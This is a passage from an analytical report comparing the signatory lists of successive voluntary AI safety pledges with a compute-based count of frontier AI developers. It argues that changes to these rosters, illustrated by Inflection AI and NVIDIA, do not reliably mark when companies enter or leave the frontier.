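The group had grown from four companies to sixteen in 14 months, but this is weak evidence about the frontier. Of the nine companies that joined after July 2023, only NVIDIA is in the compute-based count. The companies promised, among other things, to test their systems before release, protect their model weights, help people recognise AI-generated content and report their systems' limitations, all of which a company with modest models could do. The White House called each group "leading AI companies" without explaining why they qualified. In 2024 it also described the first fifteen as American,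 although Cohere is Canadian and Stability AI is British.

The announcements are now on an archive site that the government labels "frozen in time", so they will list the same sixteen signatories whatever those companies do. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which the White House had described as building on the pledges. Revoking the order did not in itself release the companies from their voluntary promises, and it is unclear whether they still consider themselves bound.

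### What happened to the sixteen

Ten of the sixteen are on the final Seoul list, and seven of those ten were on the EU code's list in September 2026. The table also includes three later pledges.

| Company | Seoul | EU code, September 2026 | New Delhi, February 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
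| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
| IBM | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Inflection AI | Yes | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | No | Unclear | No | No |

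Only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed everything. None of the six companies in the bottom row is known to have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, so they don't count as having left the frontier. Most mainly sold something other than large general-purpose models. Adobe makes creative software, Palantir sells data-analysis software, Salesforce helps companies manage their customers, and Scale AI prepares training data. Stability AI is best known for image generators.

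Apple signed the White House pledges two months after the Seoul summit, so its absence from the Seoul list was not a departure. It could still have joined that list later, as NVIDIA and others did, but it did not. Salesforce signed the other Seoul pledge, on responsible AI. The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* includes Adobe and Stability AI among the 27 signatories of a February 2024 pledge on deceptive election content. Both companies were therefore still willing to sign pledges a few months before Seoul, at least on a subject close to their products.

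The other ten names on the Seoul list were new: 01.AI, G42, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Some of these additions reflect real change, since Mistral and xAI had both started only in 2023. But eight of the ten are based outside the United States, compared with two of the White House's sixteen. The change for Samsung and Naver, both already established in technology, was that South Korea was a host of the 2024 summit.

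### Changes to the EU code's list

Comparing two versions of the same list avoids the problem of different hosts. The European Commission's page listed 26 full signatories on 4 August 2025, plus xAI for the safety chapter. The next table follows the list through three later copies. The totals include xAI, and the last column shows how many signatories are in the compute-based count.

| Date of copy | Total | Joined since the previous copy | Left since the previous copy | In the compute-based count |
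|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 27 | – | – | 5 |
| April 2026 | 29 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA | None, if Re-AuditIA became re-inventa | 5 |
| 1 August 2026 | 22 | AI Studio Delta | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing | 5 |
| 9 September 2026 | 22 | None | None | 5 |

Between the first two copies, Re-AuditIA disappeared and re-inventa appeared. This looks like a new name for the same organisation, though nothing on the page confirms it. If so, counting them separately would add one extra departure and one extra arrival.

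The list lost eight of its original 27 signatories, or 30 per cent, in about a year. None of the eight is known to have trained a large model. The same five developers from the compute-based count stayed on the list throughout, and no others from that count joined. The list's coverage therefore stayed at 42 per cent, while its in-scope share rose from 19 to 23 per cent only because there were fewer other names.

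The Commission does not appear to have explained the removals. Under the rules in its FAQ, the eight may have withdrawn, or they may still follow the code but no longer agree to be named. The Commission may also have decided that some of them were neither current nor future providers of general-purpose models. All eight were removed between April and 1 August 2026, the day before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. That timing would fit either the AI Office tidying up the list or small organisations deciding they didn't want the attention.

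The Seoul list can't show departures of this kind, because the UK government has only ever added names to it.

### New pledges since Seoul

The India AI Impact Summit produced another list of signatories in February 2026. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments as two voluntary pledges by global and Indian companies. The Asia Group's *India’s AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* says the pledges are meant to improve how people measure AI's use in the economy, and names eleven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and four Indian organisations, BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. It introduces the names with "including", so there may be others. The earlier table therefore has "unclear" for some companies.

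All seven foreign companies had signed both the White House pledges and the Seoul commitments. The four Indian organisations are not on any of the earlier lists or in the compute-based count. India chose to include its own developers, much as South Korea had included Naver and Samsung, so the presence of the Indian organisations on a list with "frontier" in its title is not evidence that they had reached the frontier by early 2026.

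The White House accord of September 2026 had only six signatories: xAI and five companies that had also signed the Biden-era pledges (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) mentions only those five by name among the companies at a White House meeting on rules for frontier models eight weeks earlier.

Microsoft and Amazon are notably absent, although Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the chief executives agreed the text. Citing Semafor and Politico, Stan says the idea came out of a conversation between Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang helped gather support. The two companies' reasons for holding back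 are unclear, but a company's inclusion on this roster evidently depended in part on its opinion of a competitor's one-page draft.

France organised the next pledge six weeks later. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. They promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but did not agree on common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign. Three of the ten are in the compute-based count, or four if Microsoft is included.

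Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the accord and the Paris Call. Treating the Paris Call as an update to the accord would mean concluding that Google, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI had left the frontier in 41 days and that eight companies had replaced them, including Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters.

The error builds up when an analyst combines several pledges into one series. The next table deliberately does this with the final Seoul list, the EU list of August 2025 and the eleven names known for New Delhi, treating each list as an update of the one before.

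| Comparison | Names lost | Names gained | Lost from the compute-based count | Gained from the compute-based count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges (16) to Seoul (20) | 6 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Seoul (20) to EU code (27) | 11 | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| EU code (27) to New Delhi (11) | 21 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| New Delhi (11) to White House accord (6) | 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| White House accord (6) to Paris Call (10) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
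| Total | 49 | 43 | 10 | 7 |

The 49 apparent departures include some companies more than once, because they disappear, return and disappear again. The compute-based count alone still gives ten departures, two each by Meta, NVIDIA and xAI and one each by Google, Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu. Of these companies, only Inflection is known to have given up training very large models.

### Inflection AI

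Inflection is also the clearest example of a company that stayed on a list after it stopped the work that put it there. It was one of the seven companies at the White House in July 2023, when it was building a chatbot called Pi and the models behind it. Its last model in the compute-based count, Inflection-2.5, came out in early March 2024. Later that month, co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan left for Microsoft with most of the staff. The company then turned to selling AI systems to businesses.

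Two months later, Inflection signed the Seoul commitments, although it had just stopped being a frontier developer. The Seoul list still included Inflection in June 2026, and the company's name will stay on the archived White House pages indefinitely.

The exact date of the exit is open to dispute. The last large training run must have ended before Inflection-2.5 came out, and the company may have kept the option of another run for a while after the staff left. The lists would record the exit no better if it were dated a few months earlier or later.

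The team kept working after March 2024, and Suleyman went on to lead the Microsoft business that announced MAI-Base-2 in October 2026. A count of frontier developers should record Inflection's exit in 2024 and Microsoft's probable entry in 2026. The lists of pledge signatories show neither change, because Microsoft had been signing pledges since July 2023, more than three years before its own model probably crossed the threshold.

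### Dating one entry and one exit

NVIDIA is a better test of whether the lists can show when a developer joined, because its only model in the compute-based count, Nemotron-4 340B, has a clear release date in June 2024. The table compares this date, and the date Inflection's staff left, with the two companies' appearances on the lists.

| Roster | NVIDIA, entry in June 2024 | Inflection, exit in March 2024 |
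|---|---|---|
| White House pledges | Signed 9 months before | Still on the archived pages |
| Seoul commitments | On the list by February 2025, 8 months after | Signed 2 months after, still on the list in June 2026 |
| EU code | Not on the list | Never on the list |
| White House accord of 2026 | Signed 27 months after | Did not sign |

For NVIDIA, the rosters range from nine months early to more than two years late, and one never includes the company. An analyst therefore can't correct the dates by subtracting a fixed number of months. The problem is worse for Inflection, because no roster gives a date for its exit. Its absence from the EU code's first list, in August 2025, came 17 months after the staff left. That absence doesn't by itself indicate an exit, because NVIDIA was also missing from the list while the compute-based count still included it as a developer.

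Two companies are too few to calculate an average error, but they are enough to show that changes to the lists can't be used to measure entry and exit. The changes that the lists do record, such as the eight removals from the EU list, mostly involve organisations that were never near the threshold.

Epoch AI's count tracks entry much better because each model has a release date. It doesn't record exits, but an analyst could add them by dropping any developer that has gone, say, 18 months without releasing a new model above 10^25 FLOP. Inflection would then leave the count in September 2025. NVIDIA would leave three months later, but only because nobody has added its newer models to Epoch AI's list of 33 or checked whether any of them passed the threshold. The rule therefore works only if someone keeps the list up to date, and a developer that reaches the 18-month limit should count as doubtful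 until someone has looked for a newer model.
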